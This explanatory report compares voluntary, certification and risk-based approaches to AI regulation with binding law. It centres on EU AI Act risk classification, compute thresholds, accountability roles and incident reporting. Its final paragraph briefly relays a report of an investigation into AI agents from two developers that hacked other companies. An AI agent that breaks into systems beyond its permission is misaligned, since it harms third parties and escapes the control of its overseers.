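# Risk-based, voluntary and certification approaches to AI regulation, compared with binding rules

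## What are risk-based, voluntary and certification approaches, and how do they differ from binding rules?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation covers the laws, standards and public promises through which governments and companies try to limit the harm AI can do. Some of these are voluntary for developers, while others carry penalties. Their requirements can be the same for every AI product, or stricter for a system that screens job applicants than for one that sorts email.

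A binding rule is a legal duty, and breaching it can lead to a penalty, an order from an authority, or liability to the people harmed. A voluntary scheme is any code, pledge, standard or certificate that a developer can ignore without breaking the law. Certification, which is usually voluntary, is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. A risk-based approach sets duties in proportion to the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could cause, and those duties may be binding or voluntary.

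A scheme can be risk-based, binding, both or neither. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is both. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes it as the first attempt worldwide at a binding, risk-based framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes guidance that is risk-based but not binding. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* is "intended for voluntary use", but the chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) advises organisations to put the most thorough work into the highest risks and to halt development where a risk is unacceptable.

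A binding rule can also apply regardless of risk. Under the AI Act, every company that supplies AI systems or uses them in its work must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, whether the AI analyzes X-rays or recommends films. The official wording, from a recent amendment reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the company take the context of use into account. A code of ethics that sets out principles of fairness and openness for all developers, whatever they build, is neither risk-based nor binding.

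Regulating a risk differs from taking a risk-based approach. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, distinguish laws introduced because of a risk from laws whose requirements depend on the level of risk. A flat ban on all facial recognition would be only the first kind of law, while the AI Act is both.

### Trigger, checker and consequence

A scheme's force is easier to judge from three features than from its label: what triggers a duty, who checks that the developer has met it, and what happens if the developer has not. A duty may depend on the level of risk or apply to any use of AI. The developer, an outsider it pays, or the state may check compliance, or no one may. A developer that breaches a duty may face no consequFences, or it may be fined, lose a certificate, or suffer damage to its reputation.

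| Instrument | What triggers the duty | Who checks | What follows a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of ethics | Any AI work within the code's scope | Usually nobody | Usually nothing beyond criticism | ASEAN's expanded guide on AI governance and ethics, for governments and organisations in Southeast Asia |
| Voluntary commitment | The company's own promise, often only for its most capable models | Mostly the developer | Lost reputation | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers signed in Seoul in May 2024 |
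| Technical standard with certification | The organisation's decision to apply, or a customer's demand | A certification body that the organisation pays | Loss of the certificate | ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 |
| Code of practice backed by law | Supplying a general-purpose AI model in the EU, with more to do for the most advanced models | The provider and the EU's AI Office | A fine if the provider also breaches the law behind the code | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, with more than two dozen signatories by December 2025 |
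| Statute | Whatever the legislature chose; in the AI Act, mainly the level of risk | The provider or an outside body before sale, public authorities afterwards | Fines and orders | EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the examples in every row except the certificate. A code of ethics, such as the ASEAN guide, is a published statement of principles, usually with no test of compliance. A voluntary commitment is narrower because a named company promises to take specific actions. For example, the Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and respond to the results.

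The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates; independent certification bodies do that. ISO describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international standard for an AI management system, meaning the way an organisation sets up and keeps improving its handling of AI. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced that its certificate came from Schellman Compliance, a certifier accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. Accreditation officially confirms that a certification body is competent, but it is not compulsory. ISO advises applicants to evaluate several certification bodies before choosing one. The organisation seeking certification therefore chooses its own certifier, which is one reason to distinguish a paid certifier from a state inspector.

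Certification is one form of conformity assessment. ISO uses the broader term for any process that demonstrates that a product, service, system or person meets the relevant requirements, and calls it certification when a third party carries it out. In product law, conformity assessment has a narrower meaning, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements, which the law may let the maker perform alone.

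*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) defines a provider under the AI Act as an organisation that develops an AI system or model, or commissions one, and distributes it under its own brand. A deployer uses a system in its operations. For example, a company that sells diagnostic software is a provider, and the hospital that buys it is a deployer. A high-risk system is one that has a listed sensitive use or is part of a regulated product, and it must meet the Act's main requirements. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and go into many different products, and its providers have separate duties.

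The Act uses the word "code" for two instruments that differ in force: codes of conduct and the code of practice. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) lists them under separate articles. According to Gasiola and colleagues, the Act merely encourages codes of conduct for systems that pose little risk. The code of practice concerns duties that already bind the provider. Signing it is optional, but a provider that declines must still meet those duties and show by other means that it has done so.

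Standards can carry similar weight. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal duty. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". According to ISO, certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries.

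A company's commitments can become legally binding. Since July 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, has been able to accept commitments from a company under investigation and make them binding, for the AI systems it oversees directly. A company that breaks these commitments faces fines, and the office can add daily penalty payments of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover, according to the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. States can also impose sanctions other than fines. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration can recall an AI medical device, require new labelling or withdraw permission to sell it.

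### Why the same error rate can call for different duties

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. This wording predates AI policy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes the same formula from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based. NIST likewise combines an event's likelihood with the magnitude of its consequences.

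Mistakes differ in severity, so two systems with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. If an email filter and a tool that screens job applications are each wrong in 2 per cent of cases, each makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. The filter wrongly sends genuine messages to the junk folder, and the screening tool wrongly rejects qualified people. If each misfiled message wastes one minute of its reader's time, the filter's mistakes waste a little over three hours in total, spread across many people. If one in ten of the wrongly rejected applicants would have got the job, the screening tool's mistakes deprive 20 people of a job.

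The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

expected harm per case = probability of harm × severity of harm

If a misfiled message has a severity of 1 and a wrongful rejection has a severity of 1,000, the filter scores 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 and the screening tool scores 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. The weights are arbitrary, but the ranking holds for any weights that count a wrongful rejection as worse than a misfiled message. The EU's AI Act ranks the two in the same order. According to the Council of the EU's summary, spam filters are "not regulated" and recruitment systems face strict requirements.

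The probability of harm also depends on how often people catch the tool's errors. Suppose a recruiter rereads every application that the tool rejects and catches nine mistakes in ten. The tool still errs in 2 per cent of cases, but the chance of a wrongful rejection falls to 0.2 per cent. A regulator might therefore demand human review rather than a more accurate tool.

The probability also depends on which event is counted, a difficulty that Gasiola and colleagues examine at length. The filter has a 2 per cent chance of misplacing any one message. If the errors are independent, a person who receives 50 genuine messages a week has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, chance of losing at least one of them. A provider allowed to choose the event can therefore make the same product look safer or more dangerous.

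### From principles to pledges and statutes

Between about 2016 and 2020, AI policy consisted largely of principles. Researchers and executives endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017, Google issued its own list in 2018, and the member governments of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted a common set in 2019. These principles included safety, fairness and accountability, but carried no penalties for failing to meet them. Pledges by named companies became prominent after ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to a mass public. Seven US developers made commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the Seoul signatories followed in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues also record pledges by 17 Chinese companies, released in December 2024.

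Legislators had begun work well before the pledges. In October 2020, according to the Council of the EU, European leaders asked the Commission for a "clear, objective definition" of high-risk AI systems, and the Commission proposed a law in April 2021. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and South Korea and California have since passed narrower statutes. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, but its main duties for high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, have not yet begun. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and August 2028 for those in regulated products. In the recitals of the amending law, legislators cited late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision as reasons for the delay. Voluntary schemes have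 meanwhile continued alongside the statutes. The European Commission runs an AI Pact that invites companies to follow the Act's key obligations voluntarily, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### What it means for a scheme to work

A scheme works if it leads developers to act differently than they would have without it, and if this reduces harm. Evidence for this comes at three levels: disclosure, which is what a developer publishes, such as a safety framework or test report; practice, which is what its staff do, such as running tests, fixing faults or delaying a release; and harm, which is what happens to people. Success at one level does not establish success at the next, because a company can publish a testing policy and skip the tests, or run every test and miss a fault that later injures someone.

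Most studies measure only what companies disclose, because anyone can score a published document against a checklist, while a company's internal practices are hard to see from outside. Bengio and colleagues report that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and that there are still few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

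Researchers cannot observe what a developer would have done without a scheme or law, so they have to estimate this counterfactual. Suppose that 80 per cent of the companies that signed a pledge now test their models before release, up from 50 per cent before signing, a rise of 30 percentage points. If testing rose by 20 points over the same period among companies that did not sign, perhaps because customers had begun to ask for it, about 10 points can be attributed to the pledge. That estimate assumes that testing would have risen equally in both groups without the pledge. It is too high if the signatories were already planning to test more, and too low if other companies copied them.

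Companies may also change their practices while a bill is still under debate, or wait until the duty applies, so comparing the months before and after the duty starts can miss much of the law's effect.

Harm is even harder to measure. NIST notes a lack of consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, and warns that people can game or oversimplify the measures in use. Some of the worst outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to design, are so rare or so far in the future that there is no record from which to calculate a rate. A year without such an outcome is weak evidence that any scheme prevented it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that it was too early to assess in detail how the first statutes had affected developers' practice or actual harm.

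## How does a regulator decide which AI systems are risky?

The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Legislators weighed both in advance and listed the banned practices, high-risk products, high-risk uses and situations that require transparency. A provider classifies its system by comparing it with these lists and does not have to calculate the risk itself, so the classification depends mainly on what the system is for and much less on how well it performs.

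The provider must establish that its software is an AI system and determine its intended purpose before turning to the lists, according to the checklist in the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), which turns the Act into an online questionnaire, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers its responses instead of only following fixed rules. The Act therefore covers a spam filter that has learned from past messages to recognise junk, but not one that blocks a hand-typed list of senders. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its documentation, including the context and conditions.

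### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine practices that Article 5 bans. Four are harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting that an individual will commit a crime. Another four involve faces and bodies: scraping images indiscriminately to build facial recognition databases, reading emotions in workplaces and schools, deducing certain protected characteristics from biometric data, and identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement. The ninth is using AI to generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. Legislators added this ban in 2026, and it took effect that December.

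Some of the bans have exceptions. For example, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and the police may use live facial recognition to search for a missing person. Most systems covered by these exceptions are classified as high-risk instead, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The 2026 ban depends partly on a provider's safeguards. Under the amended text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may not supply a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not supply a system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly obtain the material from it without significant technical changes, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards built in. The ban can therefore cover one image generator but not another with the same abilities. A deployer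 breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

### High-risk products and high-risk uses

The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes by which a system that Article 5 does not prohibit can still be high-risk. The product route applies when the system is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. One of the Commission's examples is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

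Legislators narrowed this route in 2026. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product that needs outside assessment solely for a reason such as radio interference no longer qualifies either. For industrial machinery, the Commission can set requirements for high-risk AI under the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of having the AI Act apply directly, according to *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) from the technology law society SCL.

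The use route runs through Annex III, which covers eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, only specific listed uses can make a system high-risk, and the list is exhaustive until the European Commission amends it. In employment, these uses include recruiting and selecting people. The Commission's draft examples of high-risk systems include a tool much like the one that ranks job applicants. This tool compares CVs with job descriptions, produces scores or a "top 5", and lets recruiters override the result.

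Whether a tool falls within the listed use can depend on whether it ranks candidates or vacancies. Software that compares CVs with vacancies falls outside the listed use if it ranks the vacancies for a job seeker and shows the result to nobody else. Software that checks job advertisements for discriminatory wording also falls outside it, because it does not select anyone.

Human review does not change an AI system's risk class. A recruiter who rereads every rejected application may cut the chance of a wrongful rejection to a tenth, but the tool's purpose is still to select candidates. Under the draft guidelines, high-risk systems therefore need human oversight but remain high-risk even with it. This makes the classification less precise, since carefully and carelessly supervised tools are in the same class, but it stops providers from reducing their duties by promising supervision that their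 customers may never carry out.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Some software in a listed area does nothing more than clerical work. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class if it does not materially influence decisions, which the provider can show by meeting any one of four conditions. The system may:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
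- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption. The draft guidelines require no further inquiry into whether the system poses a significant risk, although they acknowledge that certain risks may remain. In recruitment, the Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews, checks a lawyer's bar membership against an official register or files CVs in a searchable database. Software that ranks or scores applicants goes beyond a procedural task because it makes a judgement about them, and beyond preparation because it gives a specific evaluation of each case.

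A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the exemption would not cover the ranking tool anyway. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. Software that audits past hiring decisions for bias can qualify for the exemption if it works on anonymised records, but not if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made those decisions. Customs software that scores shipments by container number, route and payment method does not profile anyone, because it evaluates goods.

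A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts. If one module extracts skills from CVs, another scores them and a third sorts the scores, the draft guidelines treat the three as one system. They treat AI agents that act together towards a high-risk purpose the same way. The guidelines are not binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the Commission's reading.

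### Transparency duties, and everything else

Article 50 is based on a different criterion, whether people might fail to realise that they are dealing with AI. It applies to systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots, to systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and to those that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. A system can fall under both Article 50 and the high-risk rules, such as a chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers, although the Article 50 duties are often drawn as a tier below high-risk. Schnitzer and colleagues allowed for this overlap in their questionnaire.

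An AI system that fits none of the lists is minimal-risk, and the tiers impose no duties on it. The companies that supply and use it still have a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

| Question | Tool that ranks job applicants | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, if it learned from past hiring | Yes, if it learned from past messages |
| Does Article 5 ban it? | No, though a version that reads emotions in interview videos could be banned | No |
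| Is it a regulated product or a safety component? | No | No |
| Does Annex III list its use? | Yes, recruitment and selection | No |
| Does Article 6(3) exempt it? | No, because it evaluates and profiles applicants | The question does not arise |
| Does Article 50 apply? | Only with added features, such as a chatbot for applicants | No |
| Class | High-risk | Minimal-risk |

A spam filter stays in the lowest risk class even if it sends a job application to the junk folder and the applicant misses out on the job as a result. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and the provider never intended the filter to select candidates.

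### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

Classifying by purpose does not work for a general-purpose AI model, which may draft emails for one customer and rank applicants for another. The Act therefore classifies these models by capability. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models and could cause harm on a large scale. Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise the definition of such harm as including serious effects on public health, safety, security or fundamental rights that can spread through the many products built on the model.

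*Article 51*, as reproduced on the legal site activeMind.legal, places a model in this class if technical evaluation shows "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Because evaluations can be slow and open to dispute, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer.

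Developers often estimate the figure with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the threshold.

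Compute can stand in for capability because larger models with more training data have generally been more capable. It is also practical because a developer can estimate compute while planning the training, but can test capability only once the model exists. The Commission describes compute as "straightforward for providers to estimate" in its guidelines on these models, as quoted in the trade publication PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the threshold or the provider expects it to.

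Training compute is only a rough substitute for capability, however. It misses improvements that come from better training methods, cleaner data, or letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models of the day, and estimates that training a model that reaches it costs tens of millions. But as chips improve, that cost falls, and more developers can reach a fixed threshold with models well behind the best.

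The Act uses a compute threshold to select which models get attention first, but evidence about capability can overrule that classification. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the classification with evidence about what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it can also update the threshold.

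None of this changes the risk class of a product built on the model. A company's ranking tool is high-risk because it is used in hiring, whether it is built on a model with systemic risk or a small model.

### The NIST framework and South Korea's high-impact category

Organisations that adopt the US framework from NIST judge their own risks instead of using such lists. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities behind the other three, including who can stop a project and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. To map risks, staff describe what a system is for, where it will operate and whom it could affect. They then use tests and other evidence to measure the risks they have found, and manage those risks by deciding which to reduce, accept or avoid.

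For the ranking tool, an employer might map how recruiters will use the scores, including the temptation to read only the top ten applications. It might measure how often the tool wrongly rejects qualified women, older applicants or people with disabilities, and then decide whether to retrain it, restrict it or drop it. This analysis is more specific than anything in Annex III because it takes into account the tool's actual error rate and whether a recruiter rereads rejected applications. But NIST does not set a tolerable level of risk, so two employers with identical test results can reach opposite decisions and both be following the framework. The framework also does not assign the tool to a risk class that a rejected applicant could cite.

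South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach but has one broad category instead of several tiers. It defines "high-impact" AI as AI that operates in a listed area and may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and decisions with a major effect on a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening. The ranking tool therefore falls in a listed area, unlike the spam filter, and its effect on applicants makes it a clear candidate for the category.

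The Korean law requires a company to review in advance whether its system is high-impact, and lets it ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. The law's phrase "significantly affect" leaves more to judgement than the four conditions in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, so the option of asking the ministry matters more. Unlike the EU act, the Korean law has no list of banned practices. Its decree sets a separate compute threshold for safety duties at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure.

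### How well classification works in practice

Lists are useful only if people can match real products to them. Before the Act was final, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business (appliedAI Institute, *Risk Classification Database*, 2024). It put 18 per cent in the high-risk class and 42 per cent in the low-risk class (appliedAI, *AI Act*, 2023). The remaining 40 per cent were unclear, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

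These figures are based on an earlier version of the law. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* notes that the 2023 work did not consider the exemption in Article 6(3), that most of the systems came from industry, and that the sample was skewed towards Germany and the EU.

A larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), collected 2,451 uses of AI from the public descriptions of 628 German startups. A language model classified these uses under the final Act, and legal experts reviewed the results. The study could not classify 69 startups, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, it classed 25.4 per cent as high-risk, 26.3 per cent as subject to transparency duties and 48.3 per cent as low-risk, and it found no banned systems. The high-risk share of the full sample would be between 23 per cent, if none of the unclear startups were high-risk, and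 34 per cent, if all of them were.

That range is much narrower than in 2023, but the two samples differ too much to show how much easier the final text made classification. Many of the remaining doubts came from missing facts. For example, battery-monitoring software may perform a safety function, depending on where a customer installs it. Shift-planning software may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on the characteristics of employees.

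The researchers contrast their 25 per cent with the Commission's 2021 forecast that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. But the forecast concerned applications, while the researchers classified each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. If only 7 per cent of uses were high-risk and they were spread at random, about 25 per cent of startups with four uses (1 − 0.93⁴) would have at least one high-risk use. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain startups, in which case the share of uses would be higher than 7 per cent. The study also left out Article 6(3), which can only lower the count. Its result does not refute the forecast, but it suggests that many more young companies will have at least one high-risk product than one would expect from the forecast alone.

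Experts reading public descriptions lack information that a product's developers have. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore asked 78 practitioners at one company with more than 100,000 employees to classify AI systems with their questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them work. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question on product law. To answer it, they had to know whether any of about 20 EU laws requires an outside assessment.

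In the observed sessions, several people answered the questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse their system, although the questions were about its intended use. As a result, they often arrived at the wrong class. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident about classifying a system with the tool alone. The study focused on where people struggled, so it does not give a general error rate. Staff at a large industrial company may also have more experience with product law than staff at a small startup.

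### Objections to risk tiers

Critics of risk-based rules doubt that a regulator can rank harms whose likelihood nobody knows. The Act partly avoids this problem because providers check uses against a list instead of estimating probabilities, and the list can change. The European Commission (2025) must review the list, Annex III, every year. It can also add to the exemptions in Article 6(3) if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that a kind of system poses no significant risk, and it must remove an exemption if such evidence shows that removal is needed for protection.

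This reply works best for familiar harms in new products, such as discrimination by a new kind of hiring software. It is weaker for unfamiliar harms, because evidence tends to appear after someone has been hurt. The Act's ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images, for example, came through an amending law almost two years after the Act entered into force. The compute threshold is better suited to unfamiliar harms because it places a model under scrutiny before anyone has identified a particular harm.

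Another objection, raised by Access Now and other digital rights groups while the Act was being drafted, is that the EU should start from people's rights rather than levels of risk. On this view, people have a right not to suffer discrimination, and the state should not let a company infringe it because discrimination is unlikely or the product is useful. The tiers seem to allow this, most visibly where the guidelines accept that some risk may remain in an exempt system. Critics also question where the Act draws particular lines. Schnitzer and colleagues cite work by the scholar Barkane, who wanted stricter rules for emotion recognition; the final Act bans it in workplaces and schools but treats it as high-risk elsewhere.

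Defenders of the risk-based approach can answer that a system's risk class does not make it lawful. The European Commission stresses that a system on the high-risk list may still be unlawful under data protection law, national law or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If a low-risk tool discriminates against an applicant, she keeps every right she had before the Act. A law based on rights also has to weigh competing interests. The Council of the EU (2026) acknowledges in the recitals to the 2026 amendments that the ban on intimate images restricts free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. It defends the ban as proportionate, partly because the ban covers only realistic images of identifiable people and leaves the essence of both freedoms intact.

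The two sides disagree more about when to weigh interests and who must act first than about whether to weigh them. A rights-based law would require a company to justify any interference with a right before using a system. Under the risk tiers, legislators decide in advance which uses require that effort, and a person harmed by a system outside the list has to rely on other laws, usually after the harm has occurred. Existing protections therefore rebut the charge that the Act trades rights away, but not the complaint that it leaves some people to enforce their rights alone.

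The third objection is that developers classify their own systems and have money at stake. An estimate prepared for the Commission in 2021, which the appliedAI Institute cites, put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 in a company with 50 employees. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must record its reasons before sale and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments shortened the entry. Authorities can demand the record, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), from the newsletter datalawgy, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

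These checks apply mainly to providers that admit their system has a listed use and then claim an exemption. A provider that decides, whether deliberately or by honest mistake, that its system is not on the Annex III list does not have to register it. An authority would have to learn of the system from a complaint, a competitor or its own inquiries. The high-risk duties are not due to begin until December 2027, so there is no enforcement record from which to judge how often that will happen.

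## What do accountability and safe handling of data require of a developer?

Codes of ethics, company pledges, certifiable standards and the AI Act nearly all call for developers to be accountable and to handle data responsibly. These requirements are too general to check. A company can hardly break a promise to take accountability seriously, but it is possible to check whether it has kept a promise to name the executive responsible for a model's cyber risks.

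### Accountability as a set of duties

Accountability means that identifiable people must justify their actions to someone who can check the justification and act on it. It consists of six duties, illustrated here with the tool that ranks job applicants.

| Duty | What the developer does | What an outsider could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Name who owns a risk | Makes one manager answerable for wrongful rejections | The manager's name, authority and budget |
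| Document decisions | Writes down why it accepted a certain error rate | The dated record, with the options it rejected |
| Keep logs | Has the tool record each ranking and the software version behind it | The entry for one rejected applicant |
| Arrange independent checks | Has someone outside the product team test the tool | The tester's report and the company's response |
| Report incidents | Tells the authorities about serious failures | The report, and the date when staff learned of the failure |
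| Give redress | Lets applicants complain and corrects wrong decisions | Complaints received and decisions changed |

Each duty is less effective without the others. A log does not help an applicant who has nowhere to complain, and nobody can hold a manager accountable for a decision that was never recorded.

The AI Act will require logs for high-risk systems. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. A provider that kept logs only for the minimum period would no longer have them if an applicant complained after a year.

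Decisions are harder to document than events, because staff may not think of them as decisions. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that AI safety involves deciding what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. She writes that providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them.

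For companies that have signed the EU's code of practice, her point applies more to the public than to the regulator. Under the code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and must be able to show them to the AI Office on request. The summaries they publish need only describe results and safeguards at a high level. The AI Office can therefore see why a company stopped testing, but only by requesting that record.

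### Who answers for a model's risks under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the code sets out who should answer for the risks of a model with systemic risk. It divides the work into four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** means supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another independent body takes this on.
- **Ownership** means managing the risks themselves and the response to serious incidents. It belongs to the executives whose business creates the risk, such as the head of research, who assign parts of it to managers below them.
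- **Support and monitoring** means helping the owners, keeping watch on them and carrying out risk assessments. At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, does this and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** means telling the board, or a similar independent body, whether the whole process is adequate. A head of internal audit or someone similar provides it, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

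Dividing responsibility for a model's risks means that the person who gains most from its release is not the only one judging them. Suppose a new model is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks. The head of research is responsible for that risk and proposes safeguards. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for the release schedule, assesses whether they are enough. Internal auditors later check whether the company ran its tests as its safety framework describes, and report to the board committee, which can question both executives.

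A company that adopts these arrangements, as appropriate to its risks, is presumed to comply with this part of the commitment, but it may choose others. The code lets smaller companies simplify the arrangements. For example, one board member can take on oversight, and the board can review the risk process periodically instead of setting up an internal audit function.

Commitment 8 also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, for example, they cannot test a model. Companies must also promote a "healthy risk culture". This is harder to verify, but the code suggests some signs, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

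Much of this depends on words such as "suitable" and "appropriate". In October 2026, over a year after the code was published, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* identified the division of responsibilities as the part of Commitment 8 that most needed clarifying and offered a detailed checklist for it.

Assurance involves the most difficult trade-offs, which Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Testing the model gives auditors the most direct evidence of dangerous capabilities, but their findings go out of date quickly as models and attacks change. Auditing the board and its procedures costs less and produces findings that last longer, but it reveals little about the model. In-house auditors reduce the risk of leaks but may lack independence, while outside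 firms are more independent but increase the risk of leaks. The researchers see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with external specialists. They also cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a company that audits once a year could release three models between audits.

Researchers found that outside checks at leading developers mostly covered particular model capabilities and information security, with little evidence of similar checks on how the companies as a whole govern risk. The companies' published safety frameworks are also weak in this area. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them against criteria drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For risk governance, which includes roles, internal oversight and auditing, the median score was 20 per cent and the highest, Anthropic's, was 49 per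 cent. A company that copied the best provision found in any framework on each point would have scored 75 per cent, so most of the missing practices already exist somewhere in the industry. The scores measure documents from 2025, not conduct, so a company with strong internal controls but little detail in its framework would have scored badly.

### Incident reports and redress

The code gives signatories between two and 15 days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious incident:

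| If the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The root-cause analysis can follow, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

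The deadline starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. This could reward a company for not looking, so the code tells signatories to search media and police reports, social media and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems.

It may still be unclear which incidents the law covers. In October 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies. Lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reached.

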